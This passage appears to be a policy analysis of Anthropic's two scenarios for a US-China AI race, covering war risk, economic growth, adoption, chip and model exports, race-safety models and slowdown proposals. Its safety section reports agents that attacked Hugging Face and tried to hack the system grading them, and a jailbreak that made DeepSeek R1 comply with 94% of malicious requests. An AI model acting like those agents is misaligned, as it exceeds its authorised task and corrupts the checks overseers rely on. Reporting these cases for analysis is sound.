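If the side that is behind expects its chances to fall from 50% to 20%, acting now preserves 30% of what is at stake. If its chances are already down to 20% and will only fall to 10%, acting now preserves 10%. A large lead that has stopped growing is therefore safer than one that is still growing. In scenario one, the lead is still growing from about seven months today, and the United States would have to get through this dangerous period before reaching the safer one.

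Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Taiwan would be an obvious target because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there, so a war would threaten the source of the American lead.

Some Chinese military scholars already see American AI as a threat. Wang and colleagues quote researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology who expect autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for military action by a "hegemonic country". Wang and colleagues also found little discussion of escalation risks in the PLA's own literature. Probasco and colleagues add that if Chinese leaders come to rely on AI to interpret foreign events, Washington may need new ways to send them credible signals.

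A preventive war still seems unlikely. Fighting a nuclear power would do China enormous damage, and China's army has good reason to wait because it doubts its own officers and plans to become world-class by mid-century. Sabotage, model theft and cyberattacks on data centers are more plausible responses to a widening lead because they would be far less damaging to Beijing.

How much a US lead in AI deters or provokes China depends on how quickly Chinese leaders think AI turns into military power. If they agree with Ding, a lead in 2028 will neither frighten them much nor make them feel that time is running out. If they agree with Anthropic, it could do both. In scenario one, Anthropic also expects Washington to use its lead as leverage over Beijing on trade and strategic competition. That gives Chinese leaders a concrete reason to fear the lead, and the paper proposes no assurance that would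 make the lead easier for them to accept.

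## Economic growth, science and world markets in the two worlds

Anthropic gives no growth rate for the "unprecedented economic growth" in scenario one and says almost nothing about growth or science in scenario two. Its economists filled part of this gap in September 2026, when they published a model of how AI could affect the American economy by 2030.

### From a capable model to a larger economy

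Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, treat the economy as a huge number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. A better AI model does nothing for output until people use it for such tasks. The gain in productivity therefore depends on a product of three numbers:

share of tasks AI can help with × share of those tasks people use it for × gain each time

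If any of the three numbers is close to zero, so is the result. Anton Korinek applied this to the second number in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model* (2026), saying that AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it. The economists put the first number at 14% and the second at 10% for mid-2026, so AI was involved in about 1.4% of the economy's work.

They then chose three sets of values for 2030. The unemployment figures for the last two sets come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

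| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks people use it for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| US GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of national income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

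Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these cases. Only the extreme case, in which GDP is growing by 15% a year in 2030, fits the words "unprecedented economic growth". It would probably require AI that improves itself, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, and some of the economists who reviewed the work considered it better read as a thought experiment.

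The boom also arrives late for a scenario set in 2028. Korinek and colleagues assume that capability and adoption follow S-shaped curves. In their extreme case, AI does about 12% of the country's work in mid-2028, and two-thirds of the productivity gain projected by 2030 is still to come. By 2030, nearly one in eight workers is unemployed, and workers together earn about what they would have earned without AI, although the economy is a third larger. If scenario one has growth on this scale, it also has the political strain that Anthropic set aside when it chose not to discuss resilience.

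Most forecasters expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was annual GDP growth of 2.5%, against 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that he expected American productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. He did not expect the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. An extra percentage point of growth a year from mid-2026 would make the economy about 3.5% larger by the start of 2030 than it would otherwise be, which falls between the modest and substantial cases.

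So far AI has raised GDP mainly through spending on data centers and the stock market boom that accompanied it, not through the use of AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts the buildout at roughly $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Spending on data centers was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Furman ran the increase through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The total effect is 0.6% when he includes the rise in AI stocks, which makes shareholders spend more. Even if the buildout keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, Furman estimates that its effect at the end of 2028 will be 0.7%.

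These figures leave out any gain in productivity, which Furman calls "debatable and not large" so far. Federal Reserve economists reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which found that most American companies use AI lightly or not at all and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. Furman told Yicai that perhaps 10% of companies had worked out how to get large gains from AI. Others had become less productive for now because they had hired people to experiment with it and the extra hours had not yet produced results. Furman is optimistic because companies use only a fraction of what existing models can do, so productivity could rise for years even if the models stopped improving.

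### How much of the growth depends on a lead

Korinek and colleagues' model has no input for the American lead over China. That is reasonable, because American companies can use the best American models in both of Anthropic's scenarios. Chip controls and defenses against distillation slow Chinese labs but do little to improve American models.

Tighter export controls would free some chips for American companies. ChinaTalk counted the equivalent of 1.48 million H100 chips that Chinese companies had smuggled in or rented abroad by April 2026. If American companies had received all of them, their compute would have risen by about 10%, which is worth about two weeks of progress under the rule that converts compute into months.

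A lead could also raise American incomes if foreign customers bought more American AI. If they spent another $300 billion a year on it because it was clearly the best, American output would rise by up to 1%, less whatever the providers spent on imported chips. That would be a very large export industry, but its effect would be smaller than the difference between Korinek's modest and substantial cases, which depends on how Americans use AI at home.

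Chinese competition could also affect American growth through the stock market, which has already shown some sensitivity to it. American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value when DeepSeek became widely known in early 2025 (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Strong Chinese models could set off another fall by cutting into the profits that investors expect. In Furman's simulation, an end to both the data center boom and the gains in AI stocks would take about half a percentage point off American growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second. That would hurt, but by his estimate it would be far from a recession.

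Chinese competition also benefits the American economy, since cheap models encourage companies to use AI for more tasks. Suppose that in the substantial case, losing access to Chinese models reduced American use of AI from 40% of suitable tasks to 38%. The gain in GDP would shrink by about a twentieth, or 0.4% of GDP, which would offset a good part of the imagined export boom.

Most of the domestic growth in scenario one would therefore probably occur in scenario two as well. A lead more clearly changes the relative size of the two economies, which Anthropic cares about for reasons of power. But then the promise of unprecedented growth is not an argument for its policies, because Americans could have the growth without the lead.

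### Science when results are public

Some of the "scientific dynamism" in scenario one already exists. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture is a famous claim about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately. The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain basic calculations can be done. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The American lead was then about half a year, so discoveries of this kind evidently don't need a lead of 12 to 24 months.

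Both proofs are also public, so a mathematician in Beijing could read and use them as soon and as freely as one in Boston. For published results, the leading country gets the credit and perhaps a short head start on applications.

A lead matters much more for results that nobody publishes. In December 2026 *The Record* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that there are unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. A government that learns first of a weakness in that cryptography can move its own systems to safer methods and may be able to read other countries' messages in the meantime. This is a strong reason to want the lead, but it concerns security rather than growth.

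A national lead also doesn't give a nation's scientists access to the best tools. Anthropic had not released the model behind the October proof, so most American researchers had no more access to it than Chinese ones did. In his April testimony for Brookings, Kyle Chan told Congress that American AI companies now share less of their most advanced research, and that university researchers have far less compute than the companies do. He recommended a larger public program to provide them with compute. Such a program would probably help American science more than extending the national lead by several months.

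Even a large amount of research done by AI may add little to growth at first. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI that speeds up the discovery of new ideas raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all three cases. Research includes physical work such as growing cells and building instruments, and the work that AI can't speed up limits the overall pace. The economists say their estimate is likely a lower bound because they left out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. More than one reviewer also thought they underestimated how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

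The life sciences are one of the fields in scenario one, and Anthropic reports that Claude can speed up work in protein design and analytical chemistry. But most drugs that a model designs in 2027 would still be in laboratory tests or clinical trials in 2028, whatever the size of the American lead. When the drugs are ready, the gains will go largely to the patients who can get them and to the companies that own the patents and run the factories. Those patients and companies may be outside the country with the best model.

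### Which country uses AI more

In scenario two, China compensates for slightly weaker models by using them more. The August 2025 plan for the AI+ initiative from China's State Council already calls for AI agents and other "intelligent" devices and software to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chan describes a policy aimed less at building human-level AI than at spreading AI through the economy, above all in physical industries where China is already strong. Robots and other "embodied AI" are a priority in the latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion national fund. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are testing robots on their assembly lines.

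Targets and trials don't show how much ordinary businesses use AI, and 5,000 robots are very few for an economy of China's size. For the United States, Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey from late 2025 in which 18% of companies used AI. That 18% employed 32% of workers, because large companies use AI more. Both figures overstate how much AI is used, since a company counts as a user even if it applies AI to only a handful of tasks.

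Jeffrey Ding thinks China is more likely than the United States to fall behind on adoption. He says China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is better at producing new technology than at getting most of its businesses to use it. His example in ChinAI is cloud computing. China has giant cloud companies such as Alibaba, but the share of Chinese businesses that use the cloud is half the American share.

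Cloud use is a fair stand-in for AI use because most companies reach AI models through the cloud. A business that still keeps its records on paper or on one office computer has more to change before an AI agent can help it. But the comparison is indirect. Chinese businesses could skip a step by using AI through phone apps, as many people skipped landline telephones, and a government that owns many large companies can order them to adopt AI. Anthropic offers no measurement for the opposite case, however, and simply states that Beijing's efforts "have paid off" by 2028.

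Korinek's model can be used to calculate how much faster China would have to adopt AI. If a follower's AI models are where the leader's were some months earlier, both in how many tasks they can help with and in the productivity gain on each task, the follower can still match the leader's overall gain by using its models for a larger share of suitable tasks.

| How far the follower's models lag in 2030 | Use it needs if the leader is at 40% (substantial case) | Use it needs if the leader is at 60% (extreme case) |
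|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 43% | 66% |
| 7 months | 46% | 72% |
| 12 months | 51% | 84% |
| 24 months | 68% | More than 100% |

The table supports Anthropic's reasoning in two places. If the lag is a few months, a slight advantage in adoption makes up for weaker models, as in scenario two. If the lag is 24 months and progress is very fast, no amount of adoption can make up for weaker models, so a lead at the top of Anthropic's range would be decisive.

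But the table also implies that if China uses AI for half as many suitable tasks as the United States, as it does with cloud computing, it gets only half the gain even with equally good models. And if adoption matters this much, raising American use from 40% to 46% is worth as much as seven months of lead. Anthropic's three recommendations include nothing to raise American use, although its own economists have shown how valuable that would be.

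The calculation has one serious weakness. It models the American economy, in which 62% of employees work in management, professional, sales and office jobs, and it leaves out advances in robotics. China's policy focuses on factories, so China could gain a great deal if AI-controlled machines improve quickly, but the table would not include those gains.

### Chinese chips abroad

According to Anthropic, China could export AI chips despite being very short of them because Chinese companies run their own models on American chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent. That leaves some older Chinese chips free for export. Huawei and Alibaba put them in foreign data centers, especially in poorer countries, and offer cheap Chinese models that run on them.

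The exchange is possible in principle, since a million H200s would replace more computing power than Huawei produces in a year. But Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports keep Huawei's chips at home. Renting American chips abroad would also free Huawei's for export, but the November rule on remote access is meant to limit such rentals from February 2027.

Huawei's small output is another limit. Epoch AI expects it to make roughly 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Exporting all of them would fill 300 data centers with 5,000 chips each, and exporting a tenth would fill 30. Thirty data centers could make Huawei important in a number of smaller countries, whose governments might well listen to Beijing more, but they could not supply a large part of the world's computing power. "Globally prevalent" could therefore describe the number of countries with a Chinese data center, but hardly the share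 of the world's AI that runs in them.

China's actual exports of AI chips are hard to judge. Chan testified that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI cloud services abroad, particularly in emerging markets, but he gave no figures for the chips involved. Chinese cloud companies can also use Nvidia chips abroad, so a new Alibaba data center there is not by itself evidence that China is exporting its own chips.

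The supply of chips could matter less if Chinese labs stop needing American ones. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June, according to Gul, it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Training on Chinese chips would strengthen China, but it also leaves fewer of them for export, which would weaken Anthropic's explanation.

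### Chinese models abroad

Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. An open-weight model runs on whatever hardware the customer has, including Nvidia chips in an American data center. Scenario two treats models and hardware as one package, and Ding calls the idea of an all-Chinese or all-American package "fanciful at best". He points to Perplexity, an American AI search company that offers its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It previously offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove its censorship.

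Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, report that by August 2026 Chinese models accounted for close to 60% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, nearly three times their share in January. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that 60% of American customers' requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

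The American figure comes from an investigation by two House committees. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China published a report on why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen had already given the main reasons in July, in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026): good performance, lower cost, more freedom to customize, and less dependence on a few American providers. They studied three companies closely.

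- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on top of Kimi K2.5. It now plans to look into phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported. SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, bought the company in August.
- DoorDash, a delivery company, sends difficult parts of its code review to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model* reported that, by DoorDash's account, this worked better than its earlier system and cost less.
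- Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said its customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, according to Chan, but the company says in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that its AI work overall runs overwhelmingly on American models.

In scenario one, Chinese AI companies cannot compete outside "a narrow group of autocracies". In 2026, however, they are competing successfully in San Francisco, where companies like DoorDash choose Chinese models for work that doesn't need the best one. A longer American lead would not necessarily change that, because a model that is good enough to answer questions about late deliveries today will still be good enough when American models are two years ahead.

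Price explains much of this. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A company that pays American prices for everything would cut its bill by 77% if it kept the hardest fifth of its work with the American provider and moved the rest to a model that costs a thirtieth as much. The saving may be smaller in practice, because a weaker model can need more tokens and more attempts to finish the same job.

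The same prices give Chinese models a much smaller share of revenue than of use. If they process 60% of the tokens at a thirtieth of the price, they earn only about 5% of the revenue, and at a tenth of the price they earn 13%. Chan confirms that American companies are far more successful commercially, and Stanford HAI judged it uncertain in December 2025 whether Chinese developers could turn popular open-weight models into lasting businesses. American labs need revenue to pay for the next generation of chips, so the revenue gap also affects the capability lead.

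OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. Its customers are developers who compare prices and switch easily, and a bank that contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic never appears in its data. Anthropic wrote in May that large companies use Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed ones, which could be true even if the OpenRouter figures are accurate. But the House report warns that OpenRouter could also "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because it misses everyone who downloads one and runs it privately.

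Whether popularity gives Beijing influence is a separate question. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle in which low prices bring users, users improve the models, and better models bring more users. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already hosts more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. The House chairmen see a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

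However, a company that has already downloaded a Chinese model depends on it only to a limited extent. Nobody in China can switch it off, and the company can replace it, as Cursor is considering doing. Furman said in *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026) that AI models do not seem to benefit from the kind of network that gave Google 90% of the search market, because people can switch between them fairly easily. A data center full of Huawei chips is much harder to replace, so China's most durable influence in scenario two would come from data centers, the part of the scenario it has the least capacity to deliver. Uren finds the report's discussion of security risks "a bit handwavy" and worries more that Chinese models will win by being good enough and far cheaper.

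Outlook India reports that Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to China's leading models. If it did so in scenario two, China would lose some of its best exports just as they became most competitive.

### Exporting American AI

Anthropic's third recommendation is for the Trump administration to keep promoting American AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer complete packages of chips, data center equipment, models and applications to foreign buyers. Anthropic argues that "locking in" American infrastructure now will deny China the footholds it would need later.

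That reasoning is sound for data centers, since a country that has just paid for one full of Nvidia chips is unlikely to build another with Huawei's. It is much weaker for models, because customers who buy American hardware can run Qwen on it as easily as Claude.

The recommendation also conflicts with the first two. The new license requirement against chip smuggling covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, the kind of market where Huawei and Alibaba do best in scenario two. American companies keep some of their strongest models from the public, and in June the government restricted foreign access to others. Each measure may be justified, but a foreign government choosing a supplier will notice that Washington can delay its chips or cut off its models. An open-weight Chinese model doesn't carry that risk once the customer has a copy.

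Chip supply is also limited. American companies are waiting for Nvidia's newest chips, so each chip sent to a data center in Brazil leaves an American lab or its customers without one for a time. The compute would still be outside China's control, but exports would compete with the growth of AI use in the United States.

Anthropic writes that Beijing wins customers in scenario two through cost and "on-prem flexibility", meaning that customers can run the models on their own machines. Anthropic's recommendation offers foreign customers neither advantage. American open-weight models could meet both demands. Some exist, including Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, but Chan considers the shortage of strong ones a glaring gap and suggests financial or other incentives to develop more. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee on China, told Rogin and Frankel that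 closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI would not be enough for America to lead.

The alternative would be to restrict Chinese models, and the House chairmen want to ban them from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A general ban would be difficult. Chan told CNBC that it could violate the constitutional protection of free speech because the models are freely available online, and Daniel Remler of CNAS said the administration may worry about harming startups that rely on them. A ban also wouldn't apply in Indonesia or Kenya, where customers would still choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, and only the Chinese models would be under their control.

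The chairmen therefore also call for a national open-weight initiative, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access would amount to authorized distillation, in which American developers train cheap, downloadable models on the answers of expensive closed ones. The export program could then sell these models in markets that want low prices and local control. But Chinese labs could download them too, and with them whatever the developers had learned from Claude or GPT. The companies that own the closed models would also be helping to create their cheapest competitors.

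## Safety practice, political rules and repression in the two worlds

Anthropic also wants the United States to lead for reasons of safety and politics. It argues that in a close race, companies release models before testing them properly and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind. A large American lead would leave time for caution and give Washington more influence over how China handles the risks. Anthropic expects the leading country to shape the rules for AI everywhere, and it fears what a dictatorship could do with AI that replaces its police and censors.

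### Why a close race can be dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

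The teams also differ from a single careful developer in that they mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows how far apart the teams are, and the leader chooses safety level s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the gap, so winning is worth about s − gap to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − enmity). The follower stops trying to overtake when the second amount is at least as large as the first, which gives the highest safety the leader can afford:

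leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

The model contains no months, but they are easy to add. If complete precautions would cost a lab 12 months, a 12-month lead is a gap of 1. The chance of disaster is then:

| Lead over the nearest competitor | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 83% | 67% |
| 4 months | 67% | 33% |
| 7 months | 42% | 0% |
| 18 months | 0% | 0% |

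The percentages follow from made-up inputs, so only the pattern matters. The pattern supports Anthropic's argument, since a leader has a reason to cut corners when four months ahead but not when 18 months ahead. But halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead. If tighter chip controls doubled the lead from four months to eight but also doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would stay at 33%.

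The nearest competitor is also usually American. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that the top American labs are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. In the first row of the table, moving China from seven months behind the leader to 18 changes nothing, because an American lab is still two months behind. It would make a difference only if American labs' aversion to losing to each other were less than about 30% of their aversion to losing to a Chinese lab.

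Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the danger on a handful of companies competing for customers and investors, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he also describes an opposing pressure. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. The 2013 model does not account for a company gaining staff or customers by being careful, because in it precautions only slow a team down.

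The model's race also has a finish line, but Anthropic denies there is one. If the first powerful AI does not settle everything, a lab loses less by coming second and has less reason to take risks.

### Ding's objection and the effect of information

Jeffrey Ding writes in ChinAI that he is not convinced a large American lead makes AI safer, and he quotes the same paper in support. The passage he quotes covers a different case, in which each team knows its own capability but not its competitors'. In that case, adding teams can make the race safer.

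This happens because only weak teams take risks when no team can see the others, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. The effect depends on how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% if the whole range of skill is worth no more than dropping all precautions. If skill is worth six times as much, adding the three teams lowers the chance from 2.1% to 0.5%. Extra teams reduce the risk only when it is already below about 5%.

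The passage is about the number of teams rather than the size of the lead, so it only weakly supports Ding's doubt. The same case supports him better in showing that when teams cannot see each other, each team's safety depends on its own capability and the number of competitors, but not on the gap between teams. A lead therefore makes a team more careful only if the team knows it is ahead.

Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. In a model of two teams with an enmity of 1, where skill matters three times as much as cutting corners, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 15% if each team knows only its own, and 30% if both teams know everything. American and Chinese labs are close to the last case, because outsiders test and rank their models within days of release. Secrecy would not be an easy remedy, because it also makes agreements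 between competitors harder to reach.

### Safety at Chinese and American labs

Anthropic cites evidence that Chinese labs take fewer safety precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused CBRN-related requests far less often than the best American models.

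The difference between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss. The count of published results is weaker evidence, because a lab can test a model without publishing the results. Company policies are also hard to compare. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark.

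None of this shows that the close race makes Chinese labs careless. They might be just as careless if they were two years behind, or more so, because a lab with fewer chips and less money can do less testing. A longer American lead also wouldn't keep their models away from criminals. If Chinese labs reach 2028 American capabilities in 2029 or 2030 and publish the weights with equally weak safeguards, criminals will get those capabilities a year or two later than they otherwise would, which helps if defenders use the extra time.

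Chinese practice has also changed somewhat since the paper came out. Moonshot, for example, kept security-related material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This precaution suits an open-weight model because someone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing requests, but has to supply the missing knowledge to teach it a skill it never learned. Moonshot did this while trailing American labs and losing access to foreign chips, so a lab under competitive pressure does not always cut safety first. However, this example covers only one company and one kind of risk, and the model is still good at hacking.

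Safety also depends on whether a model does what its developer intends, as well as whether it refuses bad requests. The worst publicly known failure of this kind in 2026 involved an American company, OpenAI. Amodei describes how a swarm of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Yet in the same essay, as Bauschard quotes it, he predicts that Chinese projects will "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". The paper's figures cannot support that comparison, because they only measure refusals.

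After the incident, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the promise but writes that the labs have not fully kept it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. They are holding back because they compete with each other, at least as much as with China.

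### Spending the lead

Anthropic's paper treats the lead as "breathing room" for writing rules, but the slowdown Amodei proposed in September would require more of the lead than that. Amodei thinks that if companies spent an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He dismisses earlier calls for a pause because, he says, the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from, whereas they can learn many of the ways a capable system can go wrong from today's models.

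A year or two matches scenario one's lead of 12 to 24 months, which gives that figure a justification the May paper lacks. But a government that uses its lead to allow time for caution gives up that lead. If American labs delay a critical capability by 18 months and Chinese labs keep going, an 18-month lead would be gone by the time that capability arrives, and the two countries would be level at the most dangerous moment.

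An American slowdown would shrink the country's lead less if Chinese labs slowed down too. ChinaTalk argues that they would, because they learn so much from American models. If American companies delayed their releases by another six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would erase much of the lead, though probably not all of it.

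If k is the share of any American delay that Chinese labs also suffer, the longest delay before China draws level is:

longest delay = lead ÷ (1 − k)

| Share of the delay that carries over to China | With a 7-month lead | With an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 18 months |
| Half | 14 months | 36 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months | 72 months |

Nobody has measured this share, but if it is half, the present lead would be long enough for the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two". The table also shows an unwelcome side effect of Anthropic's own policies. Blocking distillation lengthens the lead, but it also makes Chinese labs depend less on American releases, so a later American slowdown would delay them less. If a seven-month lead and a share of one half became a 12-month lead and a share of zero, the longest possible delay would fall from 14 months to 12.

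Anthropic has begun to slow down slightly. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that it doesn't allow any new model that advances the frontier to do research on its successors for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two 90-day waits would fit within a seven-month lead even if they stopped all progress, which they would not.

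Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks all this is far too little. He expects that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. His group, the AI Futures Project, would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless. If he is right about the time needed, a lead of either seven or 24 months is too short, and the agreement with China matters more than the lead.

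### Whether any lead will feel large enough

Qian doubts that Washington would ever use a larger lead to regulate AI. Those who fear China's progress often point to advantages other than its models, such as its engineers, electricity supply, data and speed in putting AI to use. Qian finds much of this misleading. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the surplus for AI. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Because the fear comes from these comparisons, a larger lead in models will not remove it, and "get ahead first" can serve as an argument against regulation indefinitely.

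Events in 2026 partly support this. When Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump refused. Kumari reports that Trump said the United States was ahead and had to stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". His answer fits Anthropic's warning that governments will neglect safety for fear of falling behind. But the United States was already about half a year ahead when he gave it, and nothing in it suggests he would have answered differently with an 18-month lead.

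Amodei himself is a counterexample. At Davos in January, he said labs could not slow down because adversaries were building the same technology "at a similar pace", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September he wanted them to slow down, although the lead had not clearly grown since. He said he had changed his mind because of the speed at which AI was improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face. More such evidence of danger might persuade a government too.

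Voters already favor more caution on AI than the president does. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if they slow development. Trump can veto such rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

### Leverage over Beijing

Anthropic believes talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want a longer lead, partly for the leverage it would bring. Wiblin expects stronger export controls to help Washington negotiate if it ever wants a treaty.

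*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual deal. The threat works only if China can escape the throttling by agreeing. But Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever Beijing does, they slow China down without giving it a reason to make a deal.

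Beijing's first response was hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. The proposal invites that reading because it combines a joint slowdown with measures meant to keep China behind.

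The US and Chinese governments have nevertheless agreed on smaller things without an overwhelming American lead. In November 2024 they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Korea Times. Amodei welcomes more recent White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both measures protect both countries and require little sacrifice from either. Leverage might matter more for a limit on how fast they develop AI, because each country would have to give up a great deal.

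Such a limit would also need verification, since each side would suspect the other of secretly training a larger model. Chips could help if they recorded or reported how their owners used them. Ding points out in ChinAI that tighter chip controls undermine cooperation, especially if on-chip verification proves useful. Monitoring built into Nvidia chips would not cover a Chinese lab that trains on Huawei chips. Ding allows that the controls may be justified despite this drawback, but he wants Anthropic to acknowledge it.

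### Who sets the rules

Anthropic expects the political system that produces the most advanced AI to shape the rules and norms for AI in general. A company can export its government's rules with its product. The CNAS testimony *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* cites leaked TikTok moderation guidelines that banned videos about Tiananmen Square and about independence for Tibet and Taiwan. Turkel makes the same case about AI in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*. He concedes that American models have biases, but argues that their makers face courts, public scrutiny and independent oversight, while Chinese developers work under a centralized censorship regime.

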